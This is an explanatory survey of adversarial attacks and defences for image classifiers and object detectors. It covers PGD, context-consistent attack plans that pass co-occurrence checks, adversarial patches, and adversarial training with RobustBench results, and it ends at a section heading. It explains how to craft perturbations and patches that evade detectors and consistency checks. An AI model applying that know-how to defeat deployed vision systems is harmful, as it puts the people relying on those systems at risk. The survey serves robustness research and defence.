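# Defences against adversarial examples, and how they fare against attacks that use scene context

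## Adversarial examples, and the place of context in attack and defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research concerns photographs, where the alteration is typically noise spread over the whole picture, too faint for a person to notice. The model labels the altered copy differently from the original, often with a label the attacker chose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the input to a model that is already in use. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data or the model's parameters.

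According to NIST, two groups found early adversarial examples in 2004, for the linear classifiers used in spam filters. Neural networks were later found to have the same weakness. In 2013 the groups of Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently worked out how to find these inputs using the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as each input value changes. Researchers have since proposed many defences and tested them mostly on pictures of one dominant object. Scenes such as streets and living rooms contain many objects, which are related in ways that a model can learn and an attacker can exploit.

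### Budgets and the standard attack

Any claim that a defence works depends on a threat model, a description of the attackers the defence is meant to stop. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, requires a threat model to cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal may be to make the model output any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Researchers usually limit the attacker's capabilities with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a norm.

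Most work measures the size of a change with one of two norms. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and budgets below are in those units. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite order. For example, a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. Noise that moves every value by 8 has an l∞ size of 8 and an l2 size of about 443. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 has a size of 255 under both norms, so it is smaller than the noise under l2 but about 32 times an l∞ budget of 8.

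Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used an l∞ budget of 8 for small colour images. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, give 16 as common practice for larger images, and Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, used budgets from 10 to 50. A budget of 50 is a fifth of the full range, which is hard to call imperceptible. Budgets above half the range make the exercise meaningless because, as Mądry and colleagues remark, the attacker can then turn any picture into plain grey. They treat the l∞ budget as a workable substitute for visual similarity as people perceive it, and leave better measures to later research.

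The standard way to spend a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y its true label, θ the model's parameters, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each pixel value. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry, moves the pixel value by the step size α in that direction, and then applies Π, the projection, which pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. With ε = 8 and α = 2, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for small colour images, one step on three pixel values part-way through an attack looks like this (the values are invented):

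| Original value | Value now | Sign of gradient | After the step | Allowed range | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 127 | + | 129 | 112 to 128 | 128 |
| 64 | 60 | − | 58 | 56 to 72 | 58 |
| 254 | 254 | + | 256 | 246 to 255 | 255 |

The top value stops at 128 because it has reached the perturbation budget, and the bottom value stops at 255 because no pixel can be brighter. For a targeted attack, y becomes the label the attacker wants, and the plus sign in front of α becomes a minus so that each step lowers the loss for that label. The one-step version with α equal to ε is the older fast gradient sign method.

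PGD finds a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. To see whether it misses much, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each of two datasets and ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starting points inside the budget. The runs ended at different points, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better, though they granted that rare, isolated, worse points could exist. This is why so many papers report robust accuracy under PGD. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The figure measured with PGD is an upper bound, because a stronger attack can only lower it.

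### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the model itself to compute the gradient. NIST calls an attacker with full knowledge of the system white-box, and one with minimal or no knowledge black-box. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the network's design but not its parameters. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of attacks on seven published defences, criticises earlier papers for using these terms to describe different assumptions. By its standard, a convincing threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model.

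An attacker without the model's parameters can query the victim model many times and estimate from its outputs which changes help, or can use a transfer attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model the attacker has full access to, and then uses it on the victim. Transfer works because different models often make similar mistakes, but its success rate varies widely. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on one network, ResNet-50, with a plain iterative attack much like PGD. The perturbations fooled that network on 99.6% of images, a second convolutional network (VGG-16) on 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%. A more elaborate method in the same comparison reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on the transformer. A defence that withstands a weak transfer attack may therefore score well only because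 the attack is weak. The strictest black-box case is the zero-query attack, in which the attacker sends one image, once, and never sees the model's output.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as knowledge of the model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack around the defence, for example by computing gradients through a filter that the defender has placed in front of the model. NIST describes a history of defences that looked sound under weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. Researchers in one study circumvented 13 such defences with attacks tailored to each.

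### From one label to a list of objects

A classifier for single-object images takes the whole picture and returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the label. An object detector also has to find the objects, so it returns a rectangular box, a label and a confidence score for each one.

YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, divides the image into a grid of S by S cells, each of which proposes B boxes, for a total of BS² candidates. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) describes how these are scored. Each candidate gets an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that it contains any object, and a score for each class, assuming that it does contain one. The final confidence is the product of the two. If objectness is 0.9 and the score for "person" is 0.8, the detector reports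 a person with confidence 0.72. An attacker can therefore make the person disappear by lowering either score. Still, Cai and colleagues consider detectors harder to attack than classifiers, because the attack must deal with the location as well as the category of one or more objects.

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP), the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over all classes. A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps the true box enough, often by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

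A detector's output format does not require it to judge each box only by what is inside. Early detectors such as R-CNN did so by running the network separately on each candidate region, which was slow. Fast detectors process the image once, and in a deep network the units that decide about one box receive signals from the entire picture. Saha and colleagues point out that such a detector uses the surroundings even if its designers didn't plan for it, and that there is no straightforward way to prevent this.

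Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, measured how strong this dependence is in five detectors, from the older Faster R-CNN to the recent YOLO26 and RF-DETR. They took photographs with a single annotated object and replaced the background with another natural scene that contained nothing detectable. Missed objects rose by 90% for the least affected detector and by 227% for the most affected, while false detections fell. These percentages are relative to each detector's misses on the original photographs, so a detector that originally missed few objects can show a steep rise. The pasted objects may also look unnatural, but Zlotnikov and colleagues report the same behaviour in unaltered photographs, which they sorted by how well object and scene match. Detection was best at middling degrees of match and got worse towards both ends, so a more familiar setting does not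 always help.

Their figures also show that a single accuracy score such as mAP can hide a large number of missed objects. Faster R-CNN kept 89% of its average precision on their summary measure, even though its misses rose by 227%.

### Context, and a check built on it

Context here means the relations between the objects in a scene, and between an object and its surroundings. A common scheme from Galleguillos and Belongie, repeated in *Holi-DETR* (2025), a paper on detecting items of clothing, divides context into semantic (which things appear together), spatial (where they are) and scale (how large they are). In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) computed statistics for all three from a collection of photographs. For every pair of classes, they recorded how often the second appears given the first, how far apart the centres of their boxes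 are as a fraction of the image diagonal, and how tall and wide the second object tends to be. In their example, the probability of a chair given a table is 0.46. The background also provides context. Zlotnikov and colleagues score the match between an object class and a type of scene from −1 to 1, according to whether the two occur together less or more often than by chance.

Co-occurrence is the simplest of these to use, and a small example is enough to show both how it works and where it fails. Suppose the training data consist of five photographs, with these labels:

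1. person, car, traffic light
2. person, dog
3. car, dog
4. person, boat, dog
5. person, car

The co-occurrence matrix counts, for each pair of different labels, the photographs that contain both.

| | person | car | traffic light | dog | boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | – | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| car | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| traffic light | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| boat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

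The zero-query paper by Cai and colleagues defines a co-occurrence check that passes a detector's list of labels only if every pair of labels in the list has appeared together at least once. The check flags any other list as a possible attack.

An attacker might want the detector to label the car in the first photograph as a boat. The detector would then return person, boat and traffic light, and the check would catch the attack because the pair boat and traffic light has a count of zero. If the attacker also changes the traffic light to a dog, the list becomes person, boat and dog, which passes. An attacker who doesn't need a boat can change only the traffic light to a dog. The list is then person, car and dog, which passes even though no training photograph contains all three, because the check looks only at pairs and not at the whole list.

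The check can also reject genuine photographs. A photograph of someone walking a dog past a traffic light fails because these five photographs include no such scene. More data would fix that case, but it would also fill in more of the zeros that catch attackers. Cai and colleagues allow for a stricter version in which a pair must appear more than a threshold of η times. With η = 1, only person–car and person–dog survive in the table above, so the first photograph would fail even though it was used to build the table. As they acknowledge, no version of the matrix includes size, position or background, so a dog-sized boat parked at the kerb would pass as long as the matrix allowed that combination of labels.

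### Defences with and without context

In their survey, Cai and colleagues divide defences into context-agnostic and context-aware ones. Context-agnostic defences do not use the relations between objects. They include adversarial training (training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels), stronger model architectures, transformations of the input such as compression or blurring, and denoising. Context-aware defences include the plain matrix and checks built on neural networks, such as the banks of auto-encoders in *Connecting the Dots* (2020) and the language model in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021).

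The division is between kinds of defence, and a context-agnostic defence may well protect a model that depends heavily on context. In an adversarially trained YOLO, for example, any part of the picture can still influence every box. Adversarial training and denoising aim at a correct label in spite of the attack, while a consistency check raises an alarm but does not recover what the scene contains. A defender could run both kinds of defence, and the zero-query paper's threat model in effect adds a consistency check to detectors that already use context implicitly.

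### Three ways for an attacker to use context

Attackers have put context to work in three ways, and they make quite different demands on a defence.

One way to use context in an attack is to choose false labels that fit together. Cai and colleagues introduced this in a 2021 paper. Their attack starts from an "attack plan", the list of labels that the attacker wants the detector to return for the scene. In their example, the photograph shows two birds, and the attacker wants one of them, the victim object, to be detected as a table. The plan relabels the other bird as a chair and, if that is not enough, adds a chair where there is nothing. These helper objects can keep the list plausible to a consistency check, which is what the 2022 zero-query attack relies on, and can also support the false label through the detector's own implicit use of context. Context affects only the choice of labels.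 The attacker then perturbs the whole image with an ordinary method such as PGD, within an l∞ budget and with the plan as the target. A defence that resists or removes small noise therefore faces the same kind of noise as before, and the plan gives the attacker no extra budget. The change is fundamental for a consistency check, because the attacker has removed the inconsistency it looks for.

Context can also be used to train a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for an image in a single pass. *GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) trains one on photographs with several objects, against a surrogate model that assigns several labels to each photograph. It uses a binary co-occurrence matrix to list the pairs of classes that appear together, with a short caption for each pair. For each training image, it takes a random sample of captions and selects the one that fits the image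 least according to CLIP, a public model that scores how well a text matches a picture. The generator learns to move the surrogate's internal description of the image towards that caption and away from the original. Once trained, it needs no list of the objects in a new photograph and no attack plan. The perturbation stays within an l∞ budget, so a denoiser or an adversarially trained model again has to handle small noise. However, the noise has a different pattern from that of PGD on a single image, so a defence fitted closely to PGD could do worse on it. It is unclear whether a co-occurrence check would catch the attack. The captions describe plausible pairs, but the training does not ensure that an unknown victim model will return such a pair, so the false labels may clash.

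The remaining way is to put something visible into the scene, such as a sign with text on it or an adversarial patch. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes patches as localised patterns that an attacker can print and place where cameras will repeatedly capture them. Many patches sit on the object they attack. Saha and colleagues placed theirs in the corner of the image, away from every object of the target class, and made YOLO blind to that class; the patch can act only through the detector's use of the surroundings. In symbols the attacked image is

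x ⊙ (1 − m) + z ⊙ m

where m is a mask with ones on the patch and zeros elsewhere, z is the pattern, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask covers little, less than 6% of the picture in their experiments. Inside it z may take any legal pixel value, so the l∞ size of the change can reach 255, and no budget of 8 or 16 comes near to describing it.

Saha and colleagues conclude that defences for small perturbations may not work against patches. Methods that smooth the model's behaviour around each training image assume that the attacked image is close to the original, but a patch can move it very far away. Adversarial training could in principle use patches instead of noise, but they judged it unsuitable because each patch takes a lot of computation. A co-occurrence check has a different problem. If a patch makes a pedestrian vanish and changes nothing else, every remaining pair of detected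 objects was also in the untouched scene, so the altered scene passes the check whenever the original does.

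## Adversarial training on single-object images

Adversarial training is the most direct context-agnostic defence. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct label for each altered image. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 models trained this way, describes it as the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defences.

Most of the evidence comes from datasets in which each picture has one label. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ship and frog. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A model can score well on all three without learning which objects appear together.

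### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss, and the developer chooses θ to minimise the resulting average. Since the attacker chooses δ after θ is fixed, the formula describes a white-box attacker.

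Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training loop approximates it with PGD:

1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget, then run a few steps of PGD against the model as it now stands.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, with the original labels.
4. Change the parameters a little in the direction that lowers this loss.
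5. Discard the perturbed images and start again with a new batch.

The fifth step matters because the model has changed, and earlier perturbations may no longer fool it. Mądry and colleagues justify the fourth step with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient taken at the worst-case input. The developer can therefore find that input first and then train on it as usual. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and a true maximum, conditions that deep networks and PGD meet only approximately.

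The inner maximum has an exact solution for a linear classifier, so its effect is easy to calculate. For example, with inputs between 0 and 1, a classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and an offset of −0.2 gives x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) a score of 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. A positive score means the correct label, so the margin is 0.6. The attacker does the most damage by moving each input value by the full budget in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight.

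With a budget of 0.1, the perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). It lowers the score by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, to 0.25, so the label doesn't change. A budget of 0.2 lowers the score by 0.70, to −0.10, and the label flips. In general, an attacker with budget ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3.5ε here, so the label stays the same for any budget below 0.6 / 3.5, or about 0.17.

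The same sum explains why faint noise can change an image's score so much. If the absolute values of the weights for a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values average 0.01, they add up to about 31, so an attack with a budget of 8 out of 255 can move the score by nearly 1.

Adversarial training changes which classifier is better. Suppose a second classifier has weights (1.5, 0, 0) and the same offset. Its score on the image is 0.55, slightly worse than the first classifier's 0.6, but a perturbation budget of 0.2 can lower it by only 0.30, so the label doesn't change. On this image, the second classifier does better under the min-max objective. However, it is stable because it ignores two of the three inputs, and those inputs may be needed to tell classes apart on other images. Training a deep network involves a similar trade-off between using every available clue and using only the clues that a small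 perturbation can't reverse.

### Where the later gains came from

Progress since then is easiest to follow on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended models with AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, and a model counts as robust on an image only if it classifies the image correctly under all four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and Square Attack tries random changes to square regions without using gradients.

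The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 8.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Extra unlabelled images, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Larger network and extra images, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best model of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
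| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), changed the loss. Instead of training only on perturbed images, it adds two terms:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

The list p(x) contains the probability the model gives each class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one such list differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the output caused by a perturbation within the budget, even if the original output was wrong. If there are two classes and the attack lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.6, the first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. The total is 0.78 with β = 3 and 1.24 with β = 5, so a higher β gives more weight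 to changes in the output relative to errors on the clean image.

TRADES gained nine points of robust accuracy over PGD training on the same network, a WideResNet-34-10, and lost about two points of clean accuracy. The new loss may explain only part of the gain, because *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) reached 53.42% robust accuracy by stopping plain PGD training before the model overfitted, though on a wider network. Raising β usually increases robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, but both fell when Wu, Song and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%.

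More data has made a larger difference. Of two models with the same WideResNet-70-16 design in the November 2020 edition of RobustBench, the one trained with extra images reached 65.87% and the other 57.14%. Researchers then found that the extra images can be synthetic. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, can learn from the CIFAR-10 training set and produce millions of new images. The leading model in 2024 used 300 million of these generated images.

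Wu and colleagues measured the effect of synthetic images directly by varying their share of the training data while keeping the rest of the training setup fixed. With only the real training set, their model's accuracy was 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack and 77.16% on clean images. With nine synthetic images for every real one, these figures rose to 73.77% and 94.40%. Dropping the real images lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. Their network was a vision transformer, a design that tends to overfit small datasets, so a convolutional network would probably gain less than 17 points.

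Model size and training time account for much of the rest. Mądry and colleagues had already noticed that a very small network trained against PGD could fail to learn at all and give every picture the same label. Wu and colleagues give the following AutoAttack figures for two sizes of transformer:

| Model | Passes through the training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
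| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

They trained on a large block of Google's TPU chips and published the speeds. If one pass means 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, training took under three hours for the first row and about 43 for the last. The last row therefore took roughly sixteen times as much machine time as the first, for a gain of 3.7 points.

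*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson and colleagues, fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from model size, the amount and quality of the data, and compute. The curves showed that earlier leading models had used compute inefficiently, and they flattened out at around 90%. From a small test with people, the researchers estimated that human accuracy on such attacked images would also level off near 90%, because the attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted. If that is right, part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is due to the l∞ budget rather than the models.

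### The standings in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the model by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Second was MeanSparse, a variant that adds an operator to the same trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 73.10% under a PGD attack that replaces the operator's gradient with an approximation, so it has no proven advantage over the original network. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the stronger attack. The leading model there has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

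For ImageNet, the usual budget is 4. In July 2026, Bunzel gave the top result as 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, for MeanSparse on the large transformer Swin-L. Given the results on the two smaller datasets, that robust figure may also be too high. In a separate test on 1,000 images, an adversarially trained Swin-L without MeanSparse scored 62.3% under AutoAttack, with a margin of error of about three points either way.

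Wu and colleagues' 74.97% would lead the CIFAR-10 table, but they measured it themselves and the leaderboard did not include it. Bunzel notes that the newest entries on RobustBench date from 2024, so ranking first there is weaker evidence that a defence is state of the art than it used to be.

These percentages include images that the model gets wrong without any attack. An attacker with full knowledge of the top CIFAR-10 model can make it misclassify about 21% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. The share is also about 21% for the top ImageNet model, with a perturbation limit half as large, and 100% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 model.

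### Accuracy, compute and a gift to attackers

In the first table, PGD training gives 7.6 points less clean accuracy than ordinary training, and TRADES gives 9.9 points less. Such gaps are easy to overlook because papers on adversarial training usually compare a new model with earlier robust ones, whose clean accuracy is also low. Bunzel instead subtracted the accuracy of ordinary models from that of every adversarially trained model on RobustBench. The average differences are listed below in percentage points, where the l2 budget of 127.5 is half the range of a single pixel value.

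| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy of robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against a matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ of 8 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 of 127.5 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ of 8 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, l∞ of 4 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model shows what alternative is available, but the ordinary model may be far larger or trained on far more data. The matched comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of adversarial training itself, although Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture in about half the cases and substituted a similar one. On ImageNet, all 30 models have exact matches, but Bunzel used ordinary networks trained with the original recipes rather than the improved ones. This may understate the gap for recent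 robust models trained with modern recipes.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on clean images, and the average for robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for models from 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. However, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5%, so it makes one mistake in 200 clean images, while the robust models average about thirteen.

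Training is also slow. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training update. With the ten steps that Wu and colleagues used, every update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used a faster method known as free adversarial training, which replays each batch several times. In each replay, a single backward pass gives the gradients for both the pixels and the parameters, which the method uses to update the perturbation and the model respectively. The perturbation carries over to the next replay, so the attack gets several steps with no extra passes, although the model changes slightly at each one.

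Adversarial training takes the least compute when it uses single-step attacks, but it can then fail badly. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, studied catastrophic overfitting, in which the model stays accurate against one-step attacks but suddenly loses its accuracy against PGD, a multi-step attack. This happened in the ninth pass through the training data in an experiment with a budget of 16. Lin traced it to abnormal adversarial examples, which are perturbed images that should fool the classifier but don't. Training on them distorts the classifier's decision boundaries, which produces more of them. Lin could prevent the collapse by suppressing these examples.

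A less obvious drawback of adversarial training is that it can put other people's models at risk. Awad and colleagues tested whether an adversarially trained model makes a better surrogate for transfer attacks. They trained 36 architectures with free adversarial training and took ordinary versions of the same architectures from a public collection. For the main test they chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in both versions. They computed perturbations for 2,000 ImageNet pictures without querying the victims, using an attack designed to transfer well and a perturbation budget of 16, then tested the perturbed pictures on the victims. The table gives the victims' average accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

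| Surrogate | Adversarially trained victim | Ordinary victim |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Switching to an adversarially trained surrogate lowered the accuracy of ordinary victim models by 6 points and that of adversarially trained victims by 35. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar robust features, so a perturbation that damages those features in one network also damages them in others. The advantage of adversarially trained surrogates held both between convolutional networks and transformers and within each family.

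The experiment shows that testing an adversarially trained model with attacks made on an ordinary surrogate can make the model look more robust than it is. This matters for attacks trained on scenes, such as GAMA, because they also depend on transfer. The experiment does not show that robust models fail at the budgets for which they are claimed to be robust, since its budget of 16 is four times what RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Free adversarial training is also not the strongest method available.

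### Beyond the training budget

The min-max objective trains a model to be stable against changes of one kind, up to a set size. On CIFAR-10, an l∞ budget of 8 and an l2 budget of 127.5 cover different sets of images, and neither set contains the other. Faint noise over the whole picture can stay within the l∞ budget but exceed the l2 budget, and a large change to a single value can do the reverse. A model trained for one set may still gain some robustness in the other, but the training objective doesn't require it.

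In *MultiRobustBench* (2023), Dai and colleagues tested how well robustness carries over from one attack to another. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness testing, they ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths each on 16 defended models. Average robustness had improved over the years, but when the attacker could choose the most damaging of the 180 settings, every model did worse than random guessing, which on CIFAR-10 means below 10% accuracy. This worst-case result depends heavily on the strongest setting, because a strong enough attack would leave nothing of the original picture for any classifier to recognise. Still, the result shows that a good l∞ score does not establish robustness in general. Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models under several norms found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robust accuracy.

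In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann and colleagues built eighteen attacks for ImageNet that no l∞ or l2 budget describes. Examples include elastic warping and simulated snowfall, where the attacker optimises the shape of the warp or the position of the flakes. Defenders are not supposed to train on these attacks. Existing measures of robustness predicted performance on them poorly, and some other training strategies did better than the standard robust ones.

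Talluri describes more recent work, from 2025, in which Dai and colleagues keep training a model as new types of attack appear instead of trying to prepare it for all of them in advance. They add a penalty on how far a perturbation can move the model's raw class scores, which helps the model stay robust to older attacks. They tested more than 100 combinations of attacks. Talluri points out that the method still does not guarantee robustness to types of attack that the training has not yet included, which are the ones that most worry defenders of a model in use.

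Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much attacks under the l1 norm depend on concentrating their changes on a few values, as they tend to do. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. With the l1 budget used for CIFAR-10, an attacker could change four values across their full range or about 128 values by 8 each. Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any single value and let the attacks spread the rest of the budget over other values. On ordinary models, a cap of 32 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. The effect varied more among adversarially trained models, and no single cap suited all of them. Robust accuracy measured with concentrated changes may therefore be a poor guide to robustness against spread-out changes of the same total size, and could overestimate or underestimate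 it.

All these tests measure how much an attacker can achieve by altering a real photograph. Another question is whether robust models categorize images as people do. Earlier studies gave some reason to hope so, because they had found that images designed to steer adversarially trained networks also influence people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this more stringently on four leading robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

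They paired the classifiers and gave each member of a pair a different target class, such as lion and golden retriever. A search program then adjusted the input to BigGAN, a public image generator, until one classifier confidently labelled the picture a lion and the other a golden retriever. The search used only the classifiers' output probabilities, so obstructed gradients could not affect it. With eight classes and six pairs of classifiers, they produced 1,008 such pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

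People mostly agreed with one another. The majority verdict of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the four classifiers predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures built around their own disagreements. The average over all four classifiers has to be close to 50% whatever people see, because each picture has two possible answers and the two classifiers always give opposite ones, so a person who disagrees with one agrees with the other. The individual rates could still have differed, but no classifier stood out. People did not agree with the Swin-L, which keeps 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than with a ResNet-101 that keeps 42.2%.

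A fairer figure comes from 17 other robust models from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures are still a biased sample, since Reznik and colleagues chose them because robust models disagreed about them, and agreement on ordinary photographs would surely be higher. But people find the selected pictures fairly easy to classify. A model can give the same answer when each training photograph is changed slightly and still place the boundary between lion and retriever where a person would not.

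### Why the method has outlasted its rivals

In the November 2020 edition of RobustBench, four competitors to PGD training had clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, compared with 0.00% for an ordinary model. Their designers had mostly altered the loss or the network's internal features in ways that made particular attacks fail, and AutoAttack found the adversarial examples that those attacks had missed. Croce and Hein, who assembled AutoAttack, retested more than 50 defended models. According to Talluri, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had claimed in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. The robust accuracy of PGD training also fell, but only to 44.04%.

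In adversarial training, when PGD finds a perturbation that raises the loss, the next update trains the model against it, so the model has to become more stable where the attack succeeds. A defence that only makes harmful perturbations harder to find doesn't remove them, and a better search will find them.

Adversarial training doesn't always give this protection, because a model can lower its training loss by making the training attack fail instead of becoming robust, as Lin's single-step models did. Talluri also cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which found that TRADES, for some settings of β, batch size and learning rate, can distort the gradients enough to make a model look more robust than it is. Distorted gradients are less likely to make PGD fail when it takes several steps, so multi-step training has proved more dependable, though it takes more compute. Researchers have since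 applied it to object detectors, where the loss must also cover the position of each box.

Adversarial training does not provide a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the prediction. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so training minimises an underestimate of the loss in the min-max formula. Published robust accuracies are upper bounds for the same reason. Talluri mentions a later attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Newer attacks have changed the scores of most well-tested models by only a point or two, which is good evidence that the robustness is real, but the method does not rule out further drops under future attacks.

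## Input transformations and the problem of hidden gradients

Adversarial training requires the developer to retrain the whole model. A context-agnostic defence that requires less computation is to alter each image before the model receives it, to destroy the perturbation while keeping the object recognisable. If g is the alteration and h the classifier, the defended system returns h(g(x)) for an image x.

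*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017; presented at ICLR 2018) tested five ways of altering input images on ImageNet. The simplest averaged the model's predictions over 30 random crops of the image. The other four were meant to remove adversarial changes from the image.

### Four ways to clean an image

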